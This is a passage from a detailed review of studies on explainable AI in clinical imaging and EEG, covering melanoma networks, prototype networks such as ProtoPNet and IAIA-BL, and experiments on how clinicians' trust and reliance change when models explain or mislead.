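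Clinicians should have trusted the uncertain predictions less if the network was wrong more often on them. It probably was, because the team had adjusted its probabilities to reflect how often it was right. But the paper doesn't give separate error rates for certain and uncertain predictions, so readers can't tell how much trust should have differed between them.

Trust depended much more on whether the network agreed with the clinician, averaging 7.55 when it did and 4.80 when it didn't. When both diagnosed melanoma, trust was also somewhat higher if the network's characteristics matched those the clinician had chosen in the unaided stage (correlation 0.23). For nevi the correlation was slightly negative (−0.10), which the team thinks may be due to the "melanoma simulator" label.

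Instead of trusting the network because it agrees with her, a clinician would do better to consider how reliable her own judgment is for the lesion in front of her. *Prospective multicenter study using artificial intelligence to improve dermoscopic melanoma diagnosis* compared another algorithm with dermatologists who had rated their confidence in each diagnosis from 1 to 5:

| Dermatologist's confidence | Balanced accuracy, dermatologists | Balanced accuracy, algorithm |
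|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.8% | 75.4% |
| 2 | 58.8% | 76.1% |
| 3 | 66.2% | 76.7% |
| 4 | 80.5% | 81.1% |
| 5 | 89.9% | 82.0% |

Dermatologists who used this algorithm well would usually follow it when they were unsure and keep their own diagnosis when they were very confident. Trusting it more on every lesion would help them when they were unsure but could hurt them when they were very confident.

### A network with a separate diagnosis

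The 2024 network could learn only from images with dermatologists' labels. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2025), Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues used more images by adding a diagnosis head, a second output that predicts melanoma or nevus directly. Images without labelled characteristics train only this output, while labelled images train both outputs and count towards the attention loss. New training images are therefore much easier to obtain, because a hospital has to supply only the image and the biopsy result.

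But the change makes the explanation less dependable. The 2024 network had to find two signs before it could diagnose melanoma. The 2025 paper describes no rule connecting the new diagnosis to the characteristics, so its network could apparently diagnose melanoma without finding any signs of it. The outputs for the diagnosis and the characteristics share most of the network but may use different evidence, as in Shahbazian's pneumonia network.

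On test images from the same sources as the training data, the new network had a balanced accuracy of 86.5%, compared with 83.6% for an ordinary ResNet-50. On images from a clinic left out of training, the figures were 76.9% and 77.1%. The new network therefore had no advantage at that clinic, where learning to ignore shortcuts should have helped most.

### The study with 76 dermatologists

In the 2025 reader study, 51 dermatologists worked at their own computers while a webcam tracked their eyes, and another 25 wore a more precise eye tracker on site. Each judged eight melanomas and eight nevi with the network's predictions. At least two weeks later, they judged the same images in the same order with both the predictions and explanations, which showed only the characteristic the network was most confident about. The study did not include a stage in which they judged the images without the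 network's help.

| | With prediction | With prediction and explanation | P |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 76 dermatologists | 79.9% | 82.7% | 0.013 |
| Webcam group | 77.8% | 81.0% | 0.018 |
| On-site group | 84.0% | 86.3% | 0.31 |

Balanced accuracy rose by an average of 2.8 points. Thirty-four dermatologists improved, 20 declined and 22 stayed the same. Each dermatologist saw eight images of each kind, so one more correct diagnosis raised their balanced accuracy by 6.25 points. The average gain was a little less than half a correct diagnosis per person, or about 34 more correct diagnoses out of 1,216.

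In the cases with usable eye-tracking data, clinicians' agreement with the network rose from 85.5% to 87.4%, which alone could have raised their accuracy. The paper doesn't report how often they agreed with the network's wrong predictions in each stage, so we can't conclude from the gain in accuracy that they became better at spotting its errors. The researchers also didn't measure trust.

### What the eye tracking showed

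The researchers counted fixations, the moments when the eyes rest on one point. More fixations can mean that someone is uncertain or has trouble finding a feature. These are the averages per image:

| | Agreed with the network | Disagreed with the network |
|---|---|---|
| With prediction | 14.2 | 19.6 |
| With prediction and explanation | 16.7 | 22.7 |

Dermatologists made over a third more eye fixations when they disagreed with the network than when they agreed. Chanda and colleagues interpret this as greater mental effort, perhaps because dermatologists who disagree look again for something they missed. Difficult lesions could also cause more fixations and more disagreement, even if the network's diagnosis had no effect on how closely people looked. The researchers acknowledge that eye tracking can't show why someone looked at something.

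Explanations increased the number of fixations by about 17%, although part of this must come from reading the text and looking at the polygon. The German Cancer Research Center (DKFZ) nonetheless claims in its press release, *explainable artificial intelligence increases the accuracy and endurance of dermatologists*, that explanations can help prevent fatigue, especially when lesions are complex. The study did not measure fatigue or endurance. Each dermatologist saw only 16 images per stage, because pilot participants had tired with more than 20.

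One result offers only weak support for the claim about complex lesions, because it seems to depend on combining two groups whose trackers recorded very different numbers of fixations. The team rated an image as more difficult if dermatologists disagreed more about its diagnosis. In the combined data, more difficult images had slightly more fixations with predictions alone (correlation 0.14), but with explanations the correlation was only 0.01. This could suggest that explanations made difficult lesions easier to examine. However, the correlation with explanations was 0.13 within both the webcam group and the on-site group. In the on-site group, which had the better equipment, explanations hardly changed the correlation.

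### Whether the two studies really disagree

The explanations had a significant effect on accuracy in the 2025 study but not in the 2024 study. Chanda and colleagues suggest three reasons for the difference. The 2024 participants also had to rate their trust and confidence, which may have distracted them. The 2025 network was more accurate. The 2025 display showed only the most confident explanation, whereas they say the 2024 display showed every explanation, including low-confidence ones.

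The last reason conflicts with the methods section of the 2024 paper, which says that the display left out characteristics below 70% unless there were none above 70%. Some clinicians in 2024 still saw several explanations at once, so a simpler display may have helped in 2025. The extra ratings are a weaker reason because clinicians gave them in both aided stages, so the ratings would have had to interfere more with the use of explanations than of predictions. The network's higher accuracy should also have helped in both stages, though more of its explanations may also have been correct.

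Practice could also explain the difference, because explanations came last in both studies. The 2025 study compared dermatologists' first and second viewings of the images, while the 2024 study compared their second and third. People often improve most between their first and second attempts, so practice alone could have produced a larger gain in 2025. The researchers cite evidence that radiologists remember medical images poorly, which makes it less likely that dermatologists remembered individual lesions, but they could still have become more used to the task or more attentive.

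The true gain may also have been the same in both studies. Judging by the reported P values, the 95% confidence interval for the gain was roughly −1 to 3 points in 2024 and 0.6 to 5 points in 2025. A gain of about two points would fit both results. Some or all of that gain could come from practice, so together the studies provide only weak evidence that the explanations made dermatologists more accurate.

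Neither study estimates the effect of training on dermatologists' reasons, because neither describes a group that received predictions from an ordinary network.

### Trust and reliance in 223 dermatologists

Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, measured how often dermatologists changed a particular answer after seeing advice, which Chanda's papers don't report. They recruited 223 dermatologists, mostly through the German professional association. Each rated 24 lesions from 0 (definitely benign) to 100 (definitely malignant), then saw a rating from a supposed AI system and could revise their own.

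The researchers invented the advice and made it wrong for five of the 24 lesions. They told participants that the system was about 80% accurate but gave no explanations. They randomly varied the system's apparent confidence, so the dermatologists had to judge each piece of advice from the image alone. They counted ratings between 41 and 60 as wrong because these didn't indicate a definite diagnosis.

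| First answer | Advice | Cases | Right in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | 1,384 | 139 (10.0%) |
| Right | Wrong | 569 | 487 (85.6%) |
| Right | Right | 2,853 | 2,847 (99.8%) |
| Wrong | Wrong | 546 | 3 (0.5%) |

Dermatologists mostly kept their first answers. Correct advice led them to correct 10.0% of their mistakes, and wrong advice led them to abandon 14.4% of their correct answers. Accuracy still rose slightly, from 63.9% to 64.9%, because correct advice was much more common. If they had followed the system every time, they would have been right in 79% of cases, so under-reliance reduced their accuracy more than over-reliance did.

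Predictions had raised accuracy by six points in Chanda's 2024 study. One possible reason for the difference is that Küper's participants had to commit to an answer just before they saw the advice, and people may be reluctant to reverse a decision they have just made. Chanda's clinicians had given their own diagnoses at least two weeks earlier and saw the prediction together with the image.

The table also shows why agreement with wrong predictions is a poor measure of over-reliance. When the advice was wrong, Küper's dermatologists ended with a wrong answer in 625 of 1,115 cases, or 56%. In 543 of those 625 cases, they had already been wrong before they saw the advice. Clinicians in Chanda's study agreed with wrong predictions 63% of the time without explanations and 67.9% of the time with them, but they may have made many of the same mistakes unaided.

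Küper's team also asked participants how much they trusted the system. Those who trusted it more were more likely to adopt correct advice, but also to give up a correct answer for wrong advice. The paper reports that trust explained 24.1% of the differences between people in adopting correct advice and 21% in giving up correct answers. These percentages don't match the paper's test statistics, which imply about 6% and 4%. The published figures match the correlations, so the team probably forgot to square them.

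The link between trust and reliance is therefore weak, but it had the same direction for good and bad advice. If explanations raise trust regardless of whether the advice is correct, they could lead dermatologists to accept more wrong predictions as well as more correct ones. This experiment can't test that, because it compared people who differed in trust and didn't try to change anyone's trust. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a scoping review, found that 10 of 57 studies described over-reliance or related biases, and cautions that reliance can change even when clinicians report no change in confidence.

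Experience had the opposite effect to trust. More experienced dermatologists trusted the system less and kept more of their correct answers when the advice was wrong, but they also rejected more advice that would have corrected them. Küper and colleagues suggest that explanations might persuade experienced doctors to reconsider. In their experiment, the advice raised accuracy by 1.1 points for dermatologists with more than five years of experience and by 0.7 points for those with less, but the difference was not significant.

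## Prototype networks: gestational age and EEG patterns

A prototype network explains a prediction by putting part of the new image next to part of an earlier patient's image from its training data, so the clinician can judge whether the two look alike. Chanda's melanoma networks, by contrast, named a characteristic and outlined it, so a dermatologist had to know the term to check it. Nicolson and colleagues tested a prototype network with clinicians who estimated the age of a fetus from ultrasound images, and another team tested one with people reading EEGs.

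Both networks build on ProtoPNet, which Chen, Li and colleagues (2018) introduced in *This Looks Like That* to identify bird species and car models.

### From similarity to a prediction

ProtoPNet starts with the layers of an ordinary image network, which turn a photograph into a grid of 7 × 7 cells. Each cell holds a list of numbers describing its part of the photograph. A prototype is another list of the same length. The network finds the cell that is closest to the prototype and converts the squared distance between the two lists, d², into a score:

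similarity = ln((d² + 1) / (d² + ε))

The tiny constant ε keeps the similarity score finite. If ε is 0.0001, the score is 9.2 for identical lists, 2.4 for a squared distance of 0.1, and 0.7 for a squared distance of 1.

Each class has its own prototypes. Similarity to a prototype raises the score for its class and, at least at the start of training, lowers the scores for the others. Suppose a network has to decide whether a breast mass has a spiky edge, which suggests cancer, or a smooth one. It has two prototypes for each:

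| Prototype | Similarity | Adds to "spiky" | Adds to "smooth" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spiky edge A | 2.0 | 2.0 | −1.0 |
| Spiky edge B | 1.0 | 1.0 | −0.5 |
| Smooth edge A | 1.2 | −0.6 | 1.2 |
| Smooth edge B | 0.6 | −0.3 | 0.6 |
| Total | | 2.1 | 0.3 |

The difference of 1.8 corresponds to an 86% probability of a spiky edge. A radiologist can look at the stored image for spiky edge A, which contributes most. If she thinks it looks nothing like the new mass and removes it, the totals become 0.1 and 1.3, and the probability falls to 23%.

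The table doesn't show why the similarity to spiky edge A was 2.0, so the radiologist may see a resemblance that didn't affect the score.

### Training the prototypes

Chen and colleagues train the network in three stages, which they can repeat. In the first, they adjust the image layers and the prototypes together to minimise

prediction loss + λ₁ × (distance to the nearest prototype of the right class) − λ₂ × (distance to the nearest prototype of a wrong class)

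Both distances are squared and averaged over the training images. The λ₁ term, called the cluster cost, pulls every image towards at least one prototype of its own class. The λ₂ term, the separation cost, pushes it away from the prototypes of other classes. Here are two possible versions of a network, with λ₁ at 0.8 and λ₂ at 0.08:

| | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction loss | 0.20 | 0.22 |
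| Distance to nearest right prototype | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Distance to nearest wrong prototype | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| Total | 0.55 | 0.31 |

Version A predicts slightly better, but its images are almost as close to the wrong prototypes as to the right ones, so "this looks like that" would be a weak explanation. Training favours version B. The researchers also fix the final weights during this stage, at 1 for a prototype's own class and −0.5 for every other class, so the network can't compensate for a badly placed prototype by changing that prototype's weight.

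After this stage, a prototype is still only a list of numbers with no corresponding image. In the second stage, called projection, the researchers replace each prototype with the closest cell from any training image of the same class, so that every prototype corresponds to part of a real case. Projection can alter predictions, but Chen's team proved that it leaves a correct and sufficiently confident prediction unchanged if the prototypes move only a short distance. The cluster cost helps keep that distance short because it has already drawn the training images close to the prototypes.

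In the third stage, only the final weights change. A penalty pushes the negative ones towards zero, so the network relies less on reasoning such as "this is a sparrow because it doesn't look like a woodpecker".

To display a prototype, the researchers draw a rectangle around the part of the training image that matches it most strongly. The rectangle is approximate because the numbers in each cell can also depend on neighbouring parts of the image.

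The method needs only the class of each image, without outlines or named findings. Chen and colleagues compared six image networks with and without prototypes on images of 200 bird species. Prototypes raised accuracy in two networks, by up to 2.9 percentage points, and lowered it in four, by up to 3.5 points.

The training objective does not prevent two prototypes of the same class from learning nearly the same feature. Zhu, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Image Classification via Non-parametric Part Prototype Learning*, criticise existing prototype networks for this repetition. A clinician who sees three similar prototypes may count them as three separate reasons when they amount to one.

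### Keeping prototypes on the lesion

Projection guarantees that a prototype comes from a real patient, but not that it shows anything medically relevant. In *IAIA-BL* (Barnett, Schwartz and colleagues, 2021), a ProtoPNet trained to classify the edges of breast masses on mammograms was accurate on held-out images but relied on areas without medical information.

They therefore added a penalty based on a radiologist's markings. If a prototype and an image belong to the same class, the penalty grows with their similarity outside the marked area. If they belong to different classes, it grows with similarity anywhere in the image. Detailed marking is expensive, so the radiologist marked the relevant part of the mass's edge in only 30 images. For the others, the team used the mass's rough outline.

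Barnett and colleagues took the 5% of each image that matched a prototype most strongly and measured how much of it lay on the mass. The share was 94% for their network and 51% for the original ProtoPNet. The AUC for identifying the type of edge was 0.951, compared with 0.911 for ProtoPNet and 0.947 for an ordinary network. The test set had only 78 images, and the team had also changed how the network combines similarities, so the penalty may not be the cause of the difference in AUC between the prototype networks.

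The network then estimates the risk of cancer using only its scores for the three types of edge, which makes it partly a concept bottleneck. Its AUC for cancer (0.84) was lower than that of an unrestricted network (0.87) or the radiologists (0.91). It also can't yet handle most masses. The team left out 579 of the 1,136 in its collection because other tissue obscured their edges, and another 41 because their type of edge was rare.

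As with the chest X-ray penalties, a prototype in the right place could still depend on a trace the scanner left there, and all the mammograms came from one health system. The researchers left testing the model with radiologists to future work.

### Estimating the age of a fetus

Sonographers usually estimate gestational age by taking measurements, such as head circumference, and looking them up on a growth chart. In the study by Nicolson and colleagues, they had to estimate it from the appearance of the head alone. Nobody trains for this task, so the participants were experienced with ultrasound but not with estimating age this way.

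ProtoPNet chooses between classes, but age is a number, so the team divided the period from 13 to 42 weeks into 13 ranges, most of them about two weeks long. They trained the network to choose one range, such as "18–20 weeks". Even if it always chose the right one, an estimate taken from the middle of a two-week range would be off by 3.5 days on average.

The researchers also removed the restriction that each prototype belong to only one class, because a brain fold visible at 25 weeks is usually still visible at 27. One prototype can therefore count towards several age ranges.

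Their third change made the explanations shorter. The network had 65 prototypes, far more than a sonographer could look at. The team deleted every weight below 0.25, then trained the network a little further. After this pruning, the four most important prototypes accounted for 80% of the calculation on average, compared with 42% in an unpruned network. The display was therefore faithful but left out about a fifth of the calculation.

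### What ten clinicians did with it

Nine sonographers and one trainee obstetrician took part. Seven of them scanned pregnant women every day. The participants judged 65 images at each of the three stages. The explanations were prototypes and heat maps. The researchers used written instructions and videos to explain how to read the display, but avoided telling participants how to use it in their estimates.

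| | Unaided | With prediction | With prediction and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean error | 23.5 days | 15.7 days | 14.3 days |
| Estimates inside the network's range | 35% | 70% | 73% |
| Weight of advice | | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| Appropriate reliance | | 65.8% | 69.2% |
| Confidence in own estimate (1 to 5) | 3.18 | 3.33 | 3.39 |
| "I trust the algorithm" (1 to 5) | | 3.30 | 3.00 |
| Time per image | | 17.2 s | 19.6 s |

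Seeing the network's predictions reduced clinicians' mean error in estimating gestational age by 7.8 days (p = 0.008). Adding explanations reduced it by another 1.4 days, which was not significant (p = 0.6). The network's error was 9.4 days, so clinicians would have been more accurate on average if they had always followed it.

The p value of 0.6 comes from a test that treats the two stages as if different people took part in each. Nicolson and colleagues also list each person's change between the stages, which allows a more sensitive test. By our calculation, that test gives a p value of about 0.35 and a 95% confidence interval from 4.5 days less error to 1.7 days more. The study therefore can't rule out either a reduction in error of several days or a small increase from the explanations. Practice could account for some of the improvement, because the explanations came last.

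### Reliance without more trust

Appropriate reliance measures whether clinicians relied on the network when it was closer to the truth than their unaided estimates, and didn't when it was further away. It rose by 3.4 points (p = 0.3), but the published averages and standard deviations are compatible with anything from a fall of about 4 points to a rise of about 10.

It is also hard to say whether 65.8% or 69.2% is good. A clinician who moved towards the network's estimate on every image, without looking at the image, would score the percentage of images on which the network was more accurate than she was. That percentage is probably high, because the network was much more accurate than the clinicians, but it isn't in the article. Without it, readers can't tell whether the clinicians chose well when to follow the network or just followed it often.

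Most of the participants' mistakes came from relying too little on the model. In the last stage, under-reliance was about twice as common as over-reliance (p = 0.014). Like the dermatologists in Küper's experiment, participants lost more by ignoring good advice than by accepting bad advice.

The clinicians' confidence in their own estimates rose slightly at each stage. The increase from 3.33 to 3.39 was statistically significant (p = 0.014), but the analysis seems to treat every rating as independent. The p value reported for the earlier increase is far below 0.001, whereas the lowest this kind of test can produce with ten people is about 0.002. A change of 0.06 on a five-point scale would hardly matter in practice.

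Participants who found the explanations helpful gave fewer middling ratings of 3 in the last stage and more 2s and 4s. Nicolson and colleagues suggest that they were using the explanations to calibrate their confidence. This is possible, but the 4s would then have to go with smaller errors than the 2s, and the article doesn't report that comparison.

Agreement with "I trust the algorithm" fell from 3.30 to 3.00 (p = 0.45), and agreement with "I distrust the algorithm" rose from 2.50 to 3.10 (p = 0.084). Neither change was statistically significant, but both were in the opposite direction to the researchers' hypothesis that explanations would increase trust and that trust would increase reliance.

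Participants also became less comfortable with using machine learning to estimate gestational age in their own practice. Their average rating fell from 4.30 before the study to 3.50 after it (p = 0.046). The explanations may not have caused the drop, because participants gave the first rating before they had seen any predictions. Seeing the network make mistakes could have made them less comfortable. The questionnaire also covered several other statements, which makes one p value just below 0.05 less convincing.

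### Who improved and who got worse

The averages conceal large differences between people. With explanations, six participants became more accurate and four less accurate. The changes ranged from 7.1 days less error to 4.6 days more. Here are the five people whose agreement with the network Nicolson and colleagues describe individually, numbered as in the article:

| Participant | Agreement with prediction | Agreement with prediction and explanation | Change in mean error |
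|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 49% | 98% | −7.1 days |
| 1 | 29% | 37% | −7.1 days |
| 4 | 100% | 100% | −1.1 days |
| 6 | 100% | 100% | +0.4 days |
| 8 | 97% | 69% | +4.4 days |

Some of this variation must be chance. If a person's error on one image typically changed by 15 days between stages, their average error over 65 images would vary by about two days through chance alone. Changes of less than two days therefore mean little, while changes of four to seven days are harder to attribute to chance.

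Many of the differences may have a simple cause, which the comments of participants 0 and 8 illustrate. The network was much more accurate than the clinicians, so clinicians would improve if the explanations persuaded them to follow it more and get worse if the explanations put them off. Participant 8 wrote that the explanations "made me lose interest in what the algorithm thought" and reported having stopped revealing its predictions. Participant 0 wrote that seeing where the model was looking improved trust and understanding. Neither change required the clinician to distinguish good predictions from bad ones. Participant 1 is a partial exception, with a large improvement and little change in agreement, although an estimate can move closer to the network's range without falling inside it.

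Participants' age, experience and earlier opinions of AI did not predict whether explanations helped them. But with only ten participants, a correlation had to be stronger than about 0.63 to be statistically significant, so the study would have missed any predictor of moderate strength.

Only the participants' opinions of the explanations, given after the last stage, were related to the change in accuracy. Those who agreed more strongly that the explanations had helped tended to improve more (correlation −0.74 with the change in error, p = 0.014). Nicolson and colleagues conclude that participants knew when explanations helped them, and note that earlier research had found self-reports unreliable. The 95% confidence interval for the correlation is wide, from roughly −0.93 to −0.21. The link could also arise because people who like an explanation follow the model more. Following it nearly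 always improved estimates in this study, but might have made the same people's estimates worse if the network had been less accurate.

If the finding holds, a hospital couldn't choose in advance which sonographers should see explanations. It could let each sonographer try the display and switch it off, but it would need to measure their accuracy as well as ask their opinion.

### Whether the explanations matched sonographers' judgment

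Nicolson and colleagues think that some participants lost trust because the explanations didn't match how they judge an image. Sonographers are used to measurements and anatomical landmarks, but the network's explanations were based on visual similarity. None of the participants had used heat maps to analyse images before. The researchers add that an unfamiliar display takes mental effort to understand, which leaves less for the task, but they didn't measure effort.

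The participants' written comments give this hypothesis some support. Participant 5 found that "the heat maps and boxes often bore no relationship to the test image". The box was sometimes on the back of the skull and sometimes on the forehead, while the head in the test image lay in a different position. Participant 3 couldn't understand why some explanations came from pregnancies at a completely different stage. This may have happened because prototypes could count towards several age ranges, which made sense for the predictions but could make "this looks like that" explanations puzzling.

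However, the comments don't consistently match performance. Participants 3 and 5 were confused, yet their errors fell by 2.8 and 0.2 days. Participant 9 found it interesting to see how the AI reached its estimates but had the largest increase in error. Participant 6 saw no need for explanations if the algorithm had been proven accurate, which is close to the position of Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam.

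The team should be able to run a more direct test with data it already has. In the unaided stage, participants marked the regions they found most useful and chose the features they had relied on. The researchers could measure how much each person's regions overlapped with the network's and see whether people with less overlap lost more trust. The article doesn't report this comparison. Participants did differ in their own reasons, each using nearly eight different features over the whole set of images, so one style of explanation may not match everyone's reasoning.

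A mismatch isn't always a fault in the explanation. Participant 5 also noticed that the network used an area near the top of the skull where ultrasound artefacts hide the anatomy, and wondered whether the algorithm could detect something there that people can't. It might be doing that, or it might be using a shortcut, and a sonographer can't tell which from the display.

Nicolson and colleagues would rather find a format that most clinicians can use than tailor explanations to each person. They suggest linking explanations to diagnostic guidelines and training clinicians to read them. But explanations in a more familiar format can increase trust in wrong predictions. *Evaluating the Explainability of Attributes and Prototypes for a Medical Classification Model* (2024) reports this effect among six radiology experts who tested Proto-Caps, a model that combines example images with scores for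 human-defined attributes.

### A prototype network for EEG patterns

The seizure score 2HELPS2B depends on someone recognising the patterns in an EEG. In *Improving Clinician Performance in Classifying EEG Patterns on the Ictal–Interictal Injury Continuum*, Barnett, Guo and colleagues (2024) trained a prototype network to do this. It sorts 50-second recordings into seizures, four kinds of repeating or rhythmic pattern that may be harmful, and everything else. The training and test recordings came from 2,711 intensive-care patients at Massachusetts General Hospital and were labelled by 124 people.

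Two experts labelling these patterns agreed only 52% of the time on average, partly because many recordings fall between two categories. The team therefore used 30 prototypes for single categories and added 15 for recordings that lie between two, one for each possible pair. Each prototype is a whole recording instead of a part of one, and had to come from a set that at least 20 experts had labelled. Another term in the training loss penalises similarity between prototypes, which addresses the repetition that Zhu's team criticises.

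A preprint, *Improving Clinician Performance in Classification of EEG Patterns on the Ictal-Interictal-Injury Continuum* (Barnett, Guo and colleagues, 2022), reports an average AUC of 0.91 for the prototype network, compared with 0.89 for SPaRCNet, the black-box network from which its training started. The researchers call this difference highly significant, but their main test treats 35,740 recordings from 761 patients as independent. When they resampled whole patients, the prototype network had the higher AUC in only 77% of the samples, which is weak evidence of a real difference. Even if the difference is real, the prototypes may not explain it, because the new network uses 50 seconds of EEG and SPaRCNet was designed for 10.

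The AUC fell to 0.85 on recordings from another hospital. The network still classified the patterns fairly well, although both the mix of patterns and the people who labelled them were different.

### The EEG reader study

Eight people completed the reader study, including a nurse, an EEG technician and doctors from several specialties. None were EEG experts. Each person classified the same 100 recordings twice, two weeks apart, once with the network's help and once without. The researchers randomly assigned each person to get help in either the first or the second round.

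Average accuracy was 47% without help and 71% with it. Everyone improved:

| User | Without AI | With AI | Gain in points | AI came |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41% | 80% | 39 | second |
| 2 | 40% | 64% | 24 | second |
| 3 | 47% | 65% | 18 | second |
| 4 | 48% | 82% | 34 | first |
| 5 | 48% | 75% | 27 | second |
| 6 | 44% | 59% | 15 | first |
| 7 | 56% | 67% | 11 | first |
| 8 | 52% | 79% | 27 | second |

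The random order is an advantage over the three-stage design. People who had the help second gained 27 points on average, and those who had it first gained 20. Practice may explain the difference, because it raises the apparent gain when the help comes second and lowers it when the help comes first. The average of the two gains is about 23.5 points, so practice can't account for most of the improvement. The groups were small and unequal, though, because five of the 13 people invited did not complete both rounds.

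The researchers report a significant improvement for every user. For user 7, the significance depends on using a one-sided test, which checks only for improvement. The p value was 0.043, and a two-sided test would double it to 0.086.

The team also chose recordings on which experts strongly agreed. This made the reference answers reliable, but it excluded the ambiguous recordings that the in-between prototypes are meant for and that clinicians probably most need help with. Decisions took 32 seconds with the network and 25 without it.

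### Predictions and prototypes on the same screen

The study can't show how much the prototypes contributed. When users had help, the screen showed a prototype (one similar recording from the training data) and a bar chart of the network's probability for each pattern. No group saw the bar chart alone. A user could have reached high accuracy by choosing the tallest bar each time and ignoring the prototype.

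In the gestational-age study, predictions alone reduced the error by 7.8 days, and adding explanations brought the reduction to 9.2 days. If the EEG study was similar, most of the 24 points came from the bar chart, but this is only a guess because the two tasks differ. A recording of a typical seizure might teach a nurse what to look for, whereas an image of part of another fetus's skull may teach a sonographer very little.

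The users' comments were mixed. One found the probabilities useful, another thought the AI was worst at finding comparable EEGs, and a third wanted more varied prototypes. All seven who answered the survey felt better at recognising the patterns after the round with help, compared with three after the round without it. The prototypes may have taught them something, but the researchers gave them no feedback on their answers, so they couldn't check whether they had improved.

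Medical Xpress (2024), in an article provided by Duke University, adds that the users did better than people who had used a similar black-box algorithm in an earlier study. Testing the effect of the training constraint requires this kind of comparison, but because the two groups were in different studies, differences in the people or the recordings could have produced the result.

According to TechTarget, Barnett hopes that a medical professional can look at the important sections and either agree with the network or decide that it is "off the mark". The published averages don't show whether the eight users could do this, because they combine recordings the network classified correctly with those it got wrong. Each user classified every recording with and without help, so the researchers could use their existing data to count how often users gave up a correct answer for the network's wrong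 one and how often they kept their own.

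## What clinicians do when the model is wrong and explains itself

The EEG study did not show whether users rejected the network's bad advice. In an experiment published in *JAMA* in 2023, a University of Michigan team led by the computer scientist Sarah Jabbour deliberately gave clinicians bad advice to test whether they would reject it. University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes the models and heat maps the team used.

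The participants were 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. They read vignettes (short case descriptions with test results and a chest X-ray) about patients with acute respiratory failure, which is sudden, severe trouble breathing. For each patient, they judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) was to be a cause. Remaly explains that accuracy was the share of these judgments that were correct.

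Eight of the nine vignettes are relevant here. Clinicians judged two without help and six with a model's estimates, three from a standard model and three from a deliberately biased one. A random half of the clinicians also saw heat maps on the X-rays, and comparing the two halves avoids the practice effects of a three-stage study.

One biased model gave patients aged 80 or over a high probability of pneumonia. Researchers had trained it to predict age but presented it to clinicians as a pneumonia model. Its heat maps highlighted bones, which lose density with age, so clinicians could see that it was relying on something other than the lungs.

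Unaided accuracy was 73.0%. The table shows how many percentage points the models added or took away, with 95% confidence intervals:

| | Prediction only | Prediction and heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased model | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

Without heat maps, the biased models lowered clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 points, almost four times as much as the standard model raised it. Heat maps recovered an estimated 2.3 of those points, but the confidence interval runs from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better. They could therefore have undone more than half of the harm. They didn't undo all of it, because clinicians who saw biased models with heat maps were still less accurate than with no model.

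Based roughly on these figures, a model with heat maps would lower average accuracy if more than about a third of patients received biased predictions, since unbiased predictions raised accuracy by 4.4 points and biased ones lowered it by 9.1. Without heat maps, the limit would be about a fifth. If the bias concerned age, only older patients would be diagnosed less accurately.

The team added these heat maps to models not trained to be explainable. The result therefore shows a problem that constrained training has to solve, but not whether it does. A penalty for using pixels outside the lungs might have stopped the model from relying on bone, or, like the other chest X-ray penalties, it might have improved only the heat map.

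### Why a visible shortcut goes unnoticed

Jabbour says that the clinician "has to understand what the explanation is communicating and the explanation itself". For the 80-year-old's X-ray, a doctor has to look at the map, know that the coloured areas are the ones the model used, realise that bone is no evidence of pneumonia, and decide to disregard the estimate. If 70% of doctors succeeded at each of these four steps, only 24% would complete them all. Those doctors would then have to make the diagnosis themselves, and unaided clinicians were wrong in 27% of their judgments.

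Doctors who are short of time may skip the first step. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review by Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), cites an eye-tracking experiment in which physicians paid no more attention to heat maps when the advice was unsafe. This is understandable, because doctors don't know in advance which advice is unsafe. The review also describes 27 ophthalmologists who often thought they understood a model's output better than they did, so asking clinicians whether an explanation was clear won't show whether they understood the output.

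Other doctors may find the map plausible. Ribs cross the lungs on a chest X-ray, so a highlight on bone can look like a highlight on lung. Old age also raises the risk of pneumonia, so a doctor who works out that the model is using age may consider that reasonable. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* gives another example, a model that predicted deaths in intensive care partly from visits by a priest. A doctor who saw "priest's visit" in an explanation might well accept it, since priests do visit the dying, but the prediction would go wrong if the pattern of visits changed. People found this shortcut by examining the model as a whole, which is easier than noticing it in one patient's explanation.

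Some clinicians may notice that the model is wrong and still not challenge it. In *Healthcare Professionals' Perceptions of AI-Assisted Clinical Decision-Making in Jordan*, 17 of 22 interviewees worried about AI errors that look confident, and a consultant surgeon said that a junior doctor "may not feel able to question" a wrong answer. These are opinions about what might happen, and the interviewers didn't observe anyone using a model.

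Researchers can test whether doctors use the content of an explanation by scrambling it. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* describes such a test in ten cases. The researchers gave doctors a recommended insulin dose with an explanation in which the patient's features and their contributions had been shuffled, without telling them. If doctors make the same decisions with a scrambled explanation as with the real one, they are probably responding to the presence of an explanation rather than its content. Developers of constrained models could easily run the same check.

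### When a good explanation makes things worse

The heat maps over bone were poor explanations of a disease in the lungs, which should have made the bad advice easier to catch. *Fool Me Once?* (2024), which compares written and visual explanations of chest X-rays, sorts such cases into four groups. Three radiologists judged the advice and the explanation separately, and the researchers divided the explanations at the median score:

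| | Explanation scores below the median | Explanation scores at or above the median |
|---|---|---|
| Advice wrong | Revealing | Misleading |
| Advice right | Confusing | Convincing |

Explanation supervision trains a model to give explanations that experts would score highly. This makes confusing explanations of correct advice convincing, but when the advice is wrong and the training doesn't correct it, explanations that would have revealed the error become misleading. Djoumessi's retinopathy network shows what this can look like, because most of its boxes on false alarms contained real signs of disease. An average score for explanation quality hides the difference, so developers should report the score separately for right and wrong predictions.

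Changing the type of explanation doesn't reliably help either. In an experiment that Ud Din's team summarise, 92 radiologists made 2,760 decisions with AI suggestions. Heat maps didn't reduce over-reliance on wrong suggestions, with or without numerical scores for features of the image.

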